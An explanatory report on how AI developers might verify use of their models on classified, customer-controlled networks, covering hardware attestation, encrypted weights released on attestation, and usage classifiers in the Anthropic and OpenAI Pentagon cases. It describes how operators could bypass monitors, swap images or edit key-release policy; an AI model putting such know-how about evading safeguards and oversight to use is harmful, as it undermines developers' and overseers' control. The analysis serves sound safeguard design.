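# Hardware attestation and cryptographic usage logs for AI models on customer-controlled classified systems

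## What a developer wants to check and what it cannot see

Hardware attestation lets a remote party check what software a machine is running by having a computer chip sign a statement about the software it has loaded. A cryptographic usage log records a system's activity so that any later change or deletion can be detected. Both are relevant to a problem AI developers faced in the mid-2020s, when they began supplying large language models to military and intelligence agencies. The contracts limit what the customer may do with the model, but the model runs on a classified network, where the developer cannot see what users ask it to do.

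The best-documented case is that of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, because it went to court. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which calls itself the Department of War in its 2026 documents, has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the government named the company a supply chain risk. One of its stated worries was that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation.

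Neither side disputes the technical facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once Anthropic hands over a model, it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model in service. The order calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had already told an appeals court in April that it had no visibility and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Most of this rests on Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had every reason in that lawsuit to stress how little it controls. Still, the government submitted nothing to rebut them and backed away from its claim of a backdoor. The lack of access helped Anthropic in court, but it also leaves the company with no technical means of finding out whether the Pentagon keeps to the two limits.

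### Who runs what

How much a developer can see depends on who operates the machines. In its own cloud, the developer starts the model and receives the prompts on machines it controls, so it knows which model is running and can apply safeguards to each request. For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect in real time activity the company considers harmful, and sometimes intervene.

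A classified region is a set of data centers that a cloud company operates for secret government work. The developer is one of several suppliers there. Scientific American reports that Claude entered this setting in late 2024 through a platform from Palantir, a defense software company, with a cloud security level up to "secret". Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. The installed model is static, so Anthropic can change it only by training and delivering a replacement. Claude Gov includes a small monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic, which wrote the usage policy, cannot read the scores.

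This setting is growing. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced arrangements with eight companies for networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Breaking Defense (2026) called Level 7 a "semi-official" term and reported that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts.

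On an air-gapped government cluster, the government, rather than a cloud company, owns the servers and employs the administrators. The network has no connection to any other, so data cross only by a controlled manual or one-way transfer. A public example close to this is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. It moved to a classified network in 2025 and was running OpenAI's o3 model by August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the machine as a resource for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. A model running on machines that the customer owns or administers is a customer-controlled deployment.

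### Three claims

A developer who asks for proof that a customer is honoring the contract could be asking for any of the following:

1. The agreed model is running.
2. The agreed safeguards are running with it.
3. The customer uses the model only for permitted purposes.

A machine can directly check whether the model file has changed since delivery. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a computer can reduce that file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if a single bit of the file changes. If the hash of the loaded file matches the one the developer recorded at delivery, the file is the same.

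The second claim is measurable in part. A safeguard is also software, perhaps a second, smaller model that scores each prompt, and a machine can fingerprint it in the same way. The fingerprint shows that the safeguard has been loaded, but testing how well it catches what it should has to happen beforehand. Whether every request passes through the safeguard depends on how the surrounding software routes requests, so the fingerprint has to cover that software too.

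The third claim differs from the first two because it concerns purpose, which is not a property of any file. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon's work with Claude allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and certain intelligence collection, and forbade mass surveillance of Americans. Suppose an analyst asks the model to read four hundred intercepted messages and list everyone who appears in them. The model's weights are the same whether or not the policy allows the request, which may depend on whose messages they are, and perhaps on how many similar requests the analyst's colleagues made that week.

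A similar division appears in work on verifying international AI agreements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) separates checking that a declared computation is correct from checking that it complies with the rules. Its proposed method supplies raw evidence for both checks and leaves the judgment of compliance to a later stage.

### An invented deployment

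The following example is invented, and later sections use its numbers in their calculations. A US agency runs a developer's model on an air-gapped cluster that the agency owns. Agency staff send the model 1,048,576 requests a month (2^20, which is convenient for some of the cryptography), or 6,291,456 over the six-month licence. The contract forbids mass domestic surveillance. The developer has no connection to the cluster.

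That comes to about 35,000 requests a day, or one every two and a half seconds. If people with security clearances spent one minute reading each request, they would need about 17,500 hours a month, the full-time work of about 110 reviewers. They might still miss the forbidden use, because a thousand requests that each summarize one person's messages can look unremarkable individually but together amount to mass surveillance.

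### Confidential computing

Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit between machines. Data in use are harder to protect because a processor ordinarily needs them in readable form, and whoever administers the machine can then read or change them. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, defines confidential computing in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) as the protection of data in use by computing in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a region that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how the chip encrypts the region's data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. This is meant to prevent the operating system and the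 administrator from reading the region's contents or interfering with them.

A remote party needs evidence that a program is running in a TEE, and isolation alone does not provide it. Mike Bursell, the consortium's executive director, describes in a talk asking a colleague he does not trust to run a program in a TEE (Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*). The colleague says he has done so, but he could be lying, so Bursell needs evidence from the hardware itself. Remote attestation provides it. The chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software and configuration loaded into the TEE, and signs it. The remote party then compares the signed measurement with the value it expects.

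On a customer-controlled classified system, the developer uses attestation to check a machine that the customer holds. In most commercial uses, the customer is checking a cloud company's machine. The standard description of attestation, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334), includes a use case similar to the developer's. In it, a manufacturer wants to keep a machine learning model secret from attackers, possibly including its own customers, and releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds.

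Hosted AI services have been slow to adopt any of this. Google and Amazon both sell TEE infrastructure, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that their main services for running models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't offer customers TEE-protected execution through their programming interfaces. The AI developer Cohere does offer a service with attestation, and its documentation is a useful guide to what happens in practice.

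### One attestation, step by step

RFC 9334 gives names to the parties. The table fits them to the invented deployment.

| Role | What it does | In the invented deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The agency's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs | The makers of the processor and the graphics chips |
| Reference value provider | States what the measurements ought to be | The developer, for the model and safeguards; other suppliers, for firmware and system software |
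| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | Open to negotiation |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The developer |

The process begins when the server starts. Each layer of software measures the next before launching it, from code fixed in the chip up through the operating system to the program that runs the model. For claim 1 the chain has to go one step further and include the weights, because the same program can load different weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a design for public funding agencies, does include them, along with the prompt template and the security-critical settings, and joins everything in a hash chain. A common way to build such a chain, with H for the hash function, cᵢ for the i-th component and ‖ for "followed by", is

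Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ)).

The last value, M, depends on every component and on their order. Swapping out the safeguard, or leaving it out, gives a different M.

Next the verifier sends a nonce, a random number that nobody can predict and that it has never used before. On the invented cluster the nonce has to travel in on approved media. The chip then signs the measurement and the nonce together. In the grant-evaluation design the signed report is

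A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp),

and the signing key belongs to the processor. Without the nonce, the agency could record one good report in January and present it again every month.

The verifier now has to establish that the signature came from a real chip and not from a program imitating one. It checks the signature against the chip's public key. A chain of one or more certificates links that key to the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier already holds. An AI server has graphics chips as well as a central processor, so the verifier has two chains to check. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes one leading to AMD or Intel for the processor and another leading to NVIDIA for the graphics chips.

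Finally, the verifier compares M and the other measured values with the reference values and confirms that the TEE does not permit debugging, since a debugger could read its memory. If everything matches, the verifier reports a pass to the relying party. In Cohere's system, the TEE also generates its own pair of encryption keys at startup and places the public key in the signed evidence, so the other side knows that the private key exists only inside the attested environment. A developer could use the same technique with a signing key to trace messages signed later, such as log entries or alerts, to the measured software.

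It is hard to place the verifier on an air-gapped network. With Intel processors, Cohere's system relies on a token from an attestation service that Intel runs online. With AMD processors, the customer's own software appraises the processor's evidence but still calls an NVIDIA service to check the graphics chips. The hypothetical cluster cannot reach either service. The agency could run a verifier inside the network, using reference values carried in, but the developer would then depend on a verifier that the agency administers. Alternatively, the agency could send the evidence out to the developer. The evidence would contain no prompts, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that it reveals a good deal about a device's internal state, and that an attacker who learns of weak firmware can target it. A security officer would want to review the evidence before it left.

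### What a pass establishes

A pass shows the developer that genuine hardware had loaded the expected software, on the machine that answered, at roughly the time of the exchange. That time is less precise when people carry the messages by hand. The timestamp in the grant-evaluation formula is weak evidence by itself, because many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to take the time from the machine outside, which Birkholz and colleagues regard as untrustworthy for this purpose. The nonce proves only that the chip signed after the verifier created it. If the round trip to the invented cluster takes a week, the developer knows that the chip signed at some moment in that week, during which the cluster handled about 245,000 requests. The measured values may be older still, since the server can record them at startup and sign them much later.

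The evidence also covers only the machine that produced it, so one server's report will not show whether the agency is running another model on a different server. All of this rests on the large assumption that the signing key has stayed secret from an agency that physically possesses the chip.

Attestation also does not establish that the measured software is any good. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on managing the identities of AI systems, says that assurance depends on how rigorously someone evaluated the code before endorsing it. Cohere addresses this by publishing its code so that customers can rebuild it and compare the fingerprints. In a customer-controlled deployment, the developer wrote the safeguards and knows what is in them, but the agency has to admit unfamiliar monitoring software to a classified network and may well ask to inspect the source code.

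Attestation alone cannot verify claim 3, because the measurement M is complete before the first request arrives. M is the same whether an analyst gives the model the location records of a million Americans or a cargo list from a foreign port. The developer can learn about use only from software that handles the requests, and attestation can help only by showing that this software is the version both sides agreed on.

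## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and its claim of independent verification

OpenAI says that its agreement with the Pentagon leaves it in control of the software that screens the Pentagon's requests, and that it can therefore check how the Pentagon uses its models. It makes this claim in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a statement it published on February 28 and extended on March 2. Most of the contract remains secret.

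The agreement followed the collapse of the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four developers to put their models on classified networks without the usual company restrictions. Military officials thought compliance with US law was enough, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters. Anthropic wanted its two limits in the contract, and a February 27 deadline passed without a deal. The same day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and within hours OpenAI had an agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had accepted use for all lawful purposes but negotiated the right to build technical safeguards into the systems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, citing the New York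 Times.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scoring. It describes several layers of protection. The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer, and OpenAI runs a "safety stack" over which it keeps "full discretion". The other layers are OpenAI staff with security clearances, the terms of the contract, and existing law.

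OpenAI writes that this architecture "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating classifiers. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes these classifiers as small models that monitor a large one and can potentially block some of its actions.

The contract clauses that OpenAI quotes are looser than its red lines. They permit "all lawful purposes" and bar the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The February version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Altman later conceded that the initial agreement was "opportunistic and sloppy". The March additions state that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of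 U.S. persons and nationals", and extend the ban to personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said it had been assured that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement.

Purchased data is a practical concern because the Defense Intelligence Agency has already bought Americans' location records without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) recalls that episode and quotes a former Pentagon official who called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card". The word also makes checking harder, because a classifier has access to a request but not to the intention of the person who typed it.

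### Testing the claim

If OpenAI starts the model itself, it knows that the agreed model is running, as it does in its commercial cloud, and needs no signed measurement from a chip. OpenAI's statement does not mention attestation. However, OpenAI knows this only about the copy it started. An administrator of the underlying servers might be able to copy the weights and run them elsewhere without a safety stack, and OpenAI would see nothing unusual in its own copy.

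OpenAI's claim is strongest for the safeguards, because a company that runs its own classifiers can see that they are switched on and replace one that performs badly. Anthropic can do neither with the monitor in Claude Gov. OpenAI would still have to show that every request passes through the classifiers and that they work on military material. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity expects this to be hard, since the company knows these applications less well and clearance rules complicate the work. The researcher thinks the deal should be judged more by the safeguards and monitoring than by the wording of the contract.

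Whether the Pentagon uses the model only for permitted purposes is a separate question. The cloud-only rule prevents one forbidden use, running the model on board a weapon. The researcher doubts this was ever a realistic danger, because autonomous drones are attractive mainly for their ability to work when an enemy jams their communications, which requires a model on the device anyway. A model in the cloud could still help people select targets, which the researcher thinks may eventually happen.

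For surveillance, OpenAI depends on the classifiers, which can only estimate whether a request looks forbidden. The researcher argues that they need not be perfect, because mass surveillance takes a great many requests. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose an office in the invented agency sends 1,000 forbidden requests, and the classifier has only a 1 percent chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags at least one is

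1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 percent.

Even if the classifier has only a 0.1 percent chance of flagging each request, it has about a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of the 1,000. But the formula assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, and they probably aren't. If it passes the first request to summarize one person's messages because such requests are usually lawful, it will tend to pass the other 999 for the same reason. Catching the pattern requires keeping records and adding up requests across users and weeks.

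### Machines, logs and alerts

OpenAI has published little about records. Replying on May 12 to a letter from Amnesty International about its human rights policies in military settings, OpenAI (2026) said it would work with the Pentagon "to remediate" any noncompliant activity it identified. It also said it "will incorporate" technical guardrails to refuse, limit or redirect forbidden requests. OpenAI was still using the future tense more than ten weeks after the agreement, though this may only reflect the gradual rollout Altman had promised. The table sets out what the February statement, with its March update, and the May letter establish.

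| Question | What OpenAI has stated | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the machines? | The deployment is cloud-only, and OpenAI runs the safety stack | Whose cloud it is, and who administers the servers |
| Who holds the logs? | Nothing | Whether anyone keeps prompts or classifier scores, where, and for how long |
| What may leave the classified network? | Nothing | Whether OpenAI's offices receive even a count of alerts |
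| Who sees an alert? | OpenAI expects to identify some noncompliant activity itself | Who at OpenAI may look, and whether the Pentagon can withhold an alert |

How independent the verification is depends on the answers. An alert about a classified request may itself be classified, and OpenAI's staff could then read it only with the government's permission. The Pentagon would therefore control what OpenAI could learn from the classifiers it runs.

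"Independently" also seems to mean only that OpenAI need not take the Pentagon's word. OpenAI describes no role for an outside auditor, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its customer is behaving well. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that she sees a conflict of interest in the risk forecasts developers supply under their Pentagon contracts (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). Her point also applies to a company's checks on its own customer.

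### What the released contracts add

Critics asked for the contract from the start. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, promised a fuller explanation, then told a questioner that she did not feel "obligated to share contract language with you". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept in March that only releasing the contract would clear up the doubts. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract contained the NSA exclusion. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

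In September The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) A February 27 amendment to OpenAI's contract includes a section on "System Oversight". The government blacked out the whole section, so readers cannot tell whether it answers any of the questions in the table. The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, but the comparison is weak because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

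Another released document is a version of OpenAI's contract with a clause that directly concerns the safeguards, calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) traces the dispute over whether the clause ever took effect. A separate paper, signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an updated contract with the same version number as the document containing the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that this document was the signed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was an early draft, it rejected the clause, and the final agreement does not include it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause.

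If OpenAI is right, the episode shows only what the Pentagon wanted. It still matters for verification because a binding target for refusals would limit OpenAI's choice of what goes into the safety stack, which OpenAI says it alone decides. That would be true even if OpenAI still ran every classifier. Outsiders can't tell which version governs. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects the three red lines and that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross them.

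### Termination as the remedy

OpenAI names one remedy for a violation: "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." It adds that it does not expect this to happen. Jessica Tillipman, an expert in procurement law quoted by a commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, points out that government contractors usually can't just terminate when the government is in breach. She allows that OpenAI may have negotiated broader rights if the deal is an "other transaction", a more flexible type of procurement agreement, but the public doesn't know whether it did.

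Even with a clear right to leave, OpenAI would first need evidence of a breach that it could show to someone. If that evidence were an alert about a classified request, a public accusation could be a crime. Ending the contract quietly would be safer, but the Pentagon has been making sure that no single supplier can hurt it much by leaving. On May 1, it announced agreements for Impact Levels 6 and 7 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). The War Department's own release lists eight companies. MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026) quotes the official purpose as "lawful operational use".

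Anthropic's removal shows how quickly the Pentagon can replace a supplier. On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that users of Maven, a military system built on Palantir's software, had already switched. Michael said they preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model. OpenAI's February statement does not mention Maven or Palantir, so outsiders do not know who runs the safety stack when a soldier uses the model through Palantir's platform.

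### Control as a supply chain risk

Anthropic's lawsuits also bear on OpenAI's claim. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, but it interpreted only one of the two statutes the Pentagon had used. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this definition covers manipulation by "any person", whereas the first statute refers to an "adversary".

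The court found that Anthropic could influence its model even without access after delivery, because it had trained the model and could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). OpenAI says it verifies compliance partly by updating classifiers, which gives it more continuing influence over a deployed system than Anthropic had. A future defense secretary could cite the ruling to oppose the access that makes OpenAI's claim plausible. The judges also relied on Anthropic's own conduct, including past refusals by Claude, so the ruling would not automatically apply to OpenAI.

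The ruling may be overturned. One of the three judges dissented, and Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On November 20 the petition was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably take up the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

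### The same model on a cluster OpenAI does not run

OpenAI's claim of independent verification depends on who operates the software. Suppose OpenAI supplied the model in the hypothetical deployment, with the same classifiers and contract. The agency's administrators would start the model, and OpenAI would have to take their word for which one they had started. They could switch off a classifier or route requests around it. The classifier scores would stay on the agency's disks.

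A developer can replace a weak classifier in its own cloud the same day, but on the air-gapped cluster the agency has to approve the new version before somebody carries it in. If that took a month, the old classifier would screen more than a million requests before it was replaced. OpenAI would also be unable to cut off service immediately, since the model would keep running on the agency's servers even if the contract ended.

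The Pentagon agreement rules out edge devices and limits deployment to the cloud, so it does not appear to allow a cluster that the customer controls. But Venado, the Energy Department machine that runs o3, comes close to one. A developer whose model runs on such a cluster needs some other way to learn which model the customer has started, and it has the most leverage before it hands over a usable copy of the weights.

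## Encrypted models that unlock only on attested machines

A developer can encrypt a model's weights before delivering them, so that the customer can't use the model without a decryption key. A key-release service sends the key to the customer's machine only after the machine has passed attestation. NVIDIA describes how to do this in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture (a blueprint with a tested example) last updated on June 1, 2026. A companion version covers Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across many servers.

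NVIDIA wrote the blueprint for businesses that want to run a proprietary model close to their own data. NVIDIA's *Introduction* compares three ways to supply a model. A cloud service protects the developer's weights, and open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data. Confidential computing protects both, according to NVIDIA, which sells the chips and so has an interest in that conclusion. The design is meant to prevent theft of the weights and exposure of the data, not to enforce limits on use.

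### How the model unlocks

The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete simulated computer, with its own operating system, inside a TEE. The developer supplies the file from which this virtual machine starts, called the guest image. On the invented cluster, the sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* would go like this:

1. The developer builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the conditions for releasing the key. It places the key and the policy in a key management server at the agency's site.
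2. The agency's administrators configure the firmware, switch the graphics chips into confidential mode, and start the virtual machine from the developer's image.
3. The verifier issues a fresh nonce. Software inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the graphics chips, along with measurements of the image, and binds all of it to the nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the reference values. It rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates.
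5. A key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided, then sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The verifier needs evidence from both the processor and the graphics chip because the graphics chip can't attest to the whole system. Intel, which runs its own attestation service, says a graphics chip's TEE relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in it and to manage the data passing between them.

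NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests that an installation should pass before it goes into service. If an administrator changes the disk image, the virtual firmware or even the number of virtual processors, the machine should not receive the key.

The weights are delivered separately from the guest image, so measuring the image does not by itself identify the model. The key links the image to the model. If the developer uses authenticated encryption, which detects any change to the encrypted file, the image will load only a file that the developer encrypted with that key, and will return an error if an administrator substitutes another.

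### Who plays which part

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties and lists what each controls and what it should never receive. The table condenses that list and adapts it to the invented deployment.

| Party | Controls | Should not get | In the invented deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Weights, guest image, key-release policy | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs | The developer |
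| Data owner | What data go in, what the system logs and keeps | Readable weights or keys | The agency |
| Platform operator | Servers, firmware, network, monitoring | Readable weights, keys or memory | The agency's administrators |
| Application developer | Gateway, prompt handling, user permissions | Readable weights or keys | The agency or its contractor |
| End user | Prompts and files | Model internals | Agency staff |
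| Confidential computing software provider | Attestation and measurement tools | Production keys, unless it runs the key service | An outside supplier |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, release rules, key store | Administration of the servers | Open to negotiation |

The separation is much weaker when one organization fills several of these roles. In a commercial deployment, the company that owns the data may rent servers from another company, and each can check the other. On the invented cluster, the agency is the data owner, the platform operator, the end user and probably the application developer.

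*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes the same problem from the developer's side. It assumes a model owner, a data owner and a service provider that runs the machines. It treats hiding the model and hiding the data as independent goals that one system may combine, and lists delivery to a customer's premises as one use of a hidden model. The model owner should be able to confirm that only software it authorized can access the weights, without trusting either of the other two parties.

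However, the paper also requires the service provider to guarantee that the hardware's signing key has not leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly. A cloud company can give a developer that guarantee as a fairly neutral third party. On an agency-owned cluster, the guarantee would come from the agency, which is the customer whose conduct the developer wants to check.

### What the design does not cover

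The design is supposed to stop administrators from reading the virtual machine's memory, copying decrypted weights from a disk or attaching debugging tools. NVIDIA lists several dangers that it does not cover:

- a malicious guest image from the developer
- vulnerable software inside the image
- an application that records prompts
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
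- side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing
- physical attack

An administrator can also switch the machine off.

A malicious image is mainly a risk to the agency. The validated image has no remote login or administrator's command line, so the agency's staff could not inspect the software while it ran on their classified network. NVIDIA thinks the parties can usually agree on signed files and measurements without reading all of each other's source code. For high-assurance deployments, it says a customer may want a source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build, which lets the customer compile the code and confirm that it matches the delivered image.

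The developer worries more about physical attacks. NVIDIA advises operators of the Kubernetes version to keep their servers in physically secure data centers. This protects against outside intruders but not against the agency, which runs the data center.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set stricter requirements for models with dangerous capabilities, using a RAND scale of five security levels. The top two levels cover theft attempts by leading cyber-capable institutions and by states. At those levels, they report, RAND requires a TEE with protections against physical attack, an encryption key that the TEE itself generates and stores, and audited, signed code. NVIDIA's blueprint provides for signed code but doesn't address physical attack, and the developer's key is created outside the TEE and stored on a separate server. A developer whose model needs one of the top two levels would have to add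 protections before shipping the model to a site the developer doesn't control.

Outsiders also have trouble checking NVIDIA's part of the system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, had to piece together how the graphics chips' protection works from scattered and incomplete documents. The only open-source component it found was the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises organizations to adopt confidential computing only when the expected security benefits exceed the development costs, and to account for the remaining risks. It also asks suppliers to make every component the protection depends on open to remote attestation.

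### Hardware and speed

NVIDIA's validated example is a Dell server with two AMD processors and eight GPUs. Each GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies single-GPU mode, which limits a virtual machine to one GPU, so a large model doesn't fit. The model in NVIDIA's speed tests has 397 billion parameters at about one byte each, so its weights alone need roughly four times the memory of one GPU.

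Other NVIDIA systems don't have this limit. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says the company's HGX B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight graphics chips together and encrypt the links between them. But NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* warns that validating one chip generation, driver or firmware version does not automatically cover another. An agency running a frontier model would probably need its own validation, and might have to repeat it after a firmware update.

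NVIDIA ran the speed tests on an HGX B300 system, using the same software and settings with confidential mode on and off. It sent between 4 and 256 requests at a time, with inputs of 1,024 or 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 percent and increased the time to produce each token by 0.9 to 8.1 percent. The headline figure of 98 percent of normal performance is close to the best case. The median loss of throughput was 3.5 percent, and only two of the fourteen tests lost 2 percent or less. NVIDIA lists the wait for the first token among its measurements but gives no figures for it.

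These are a vendor's results for one model on one system. Even so, an agency that lost 7.5 percent of its throughput could recover it with about 8 percent more hardware, so it is unlikely to reject the design over speed. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow individual requests.

### Working without a network

The standard version of this process calls several outside online services. NVIDIA runs three for its graphics chips: one checks attestation evidence, one supplies reference values for firmware and drivers, and one reports whether a certificate has been revoked. The processor's evidence must also be checked. Fortanix, which supplies the key-release software in NVIDIA's example, says its product verifies that evidence through services from AMD, Intel or Microsoft's Azure cloud.

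An air-gapped cluster needs a local replacement for each. A local verifier is not enough, because Intel's optional local verifier for NVIDIA chips still gets its reference values from NVIDIA's online service. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* therefore tells operators of air-gapped systems to store the graphics chips' reference values in advance. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product, Trust Outpost, that runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of the reference values and the revocation data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

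The key server also has to be inside the boundary, which is a smaller change because the virtual-machine version of the blueprint already puts it on the customer's premises. With everything local, the nonce no longer has to travel on approved media, and the verifier receives the response almost immediately.

Stored revocation data goes out of date, though, and NVIDIA's tests require the verifier to refuse the key if the data is missing or has expired. If each copy were valid for 30 days, the agency would have to bring in a new one every month, and the model would stay locked on a server that restarted on day 31 without it. But if NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate the day after an import, the verifier would go on accepting that chip for another 29 days, during which the cluster would handle about a million requests. A longer validity period would make the model more dependable for the agency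 but expose the developer to revoked chips for longer. Neither expiry nor revocation would affect a server that was already running until it next had to attest.

### Who holds the key

In NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the developer manages the verifier, the reference values and the key-release service, or appoints someone else to. On a connected system, the developer could do this from its own offices. On the air-gapped cluster, whoever does it has to work in the agency's building or rely on people who do.

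If the agency's administrators run the key service, the protection depends on their good faith. An administrator who can edit the release policy can add the measurement of a different image, perhaps one without the safeguard, and the service will send that image the key with every signature still valid. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers that are not covered.

The developer could instead send its own employees with security clearances. They could see the record of every key release and refuse to change the policy, but they would work there only with the agency's permission and could report only what it allowed. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes another option, "Confidential Bare-Metal", in which an AI company operates and verifies dedicated machines on a customer's premises. This would give the developer much of the control that OpenAI claims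 in its cloud arrangement. But the agency would have to let a supplier run computers on its classified network, and it would no longer control the cluster.

A compromise would be to store the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for keeping keys, configured to accept a new policy only when both the developer and the agency sign it. NVIDIA's key-release design allows for such modules, but the two-signature rule would be an addition. The agency could then run the model every day but could not change the policy on its own. It also could not install an urgent fix to the image until the developer had signed the new policy.

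Developer control over the key also creates a political problem. NVIDIA's acceptance tests include a case in which the developer disables the key and the model then fails to start. A developer with that power would have the "kill switch" that the Pentagon feared and Anthropic denied having, at least when the model next restarts. The agency would so have a strong reason to insist on a key that works without the developer's cooperation.

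### What the developer learns

Once the key is inside the boundary, the developer receives no information automatically. The key service keeps an audit record, and NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* specifies that each decision should produce a signal with the key's identifier, a request number and the policy version. These signals go to the platform operator and the security team, which are both part of the agency on the hypothetical cluster.

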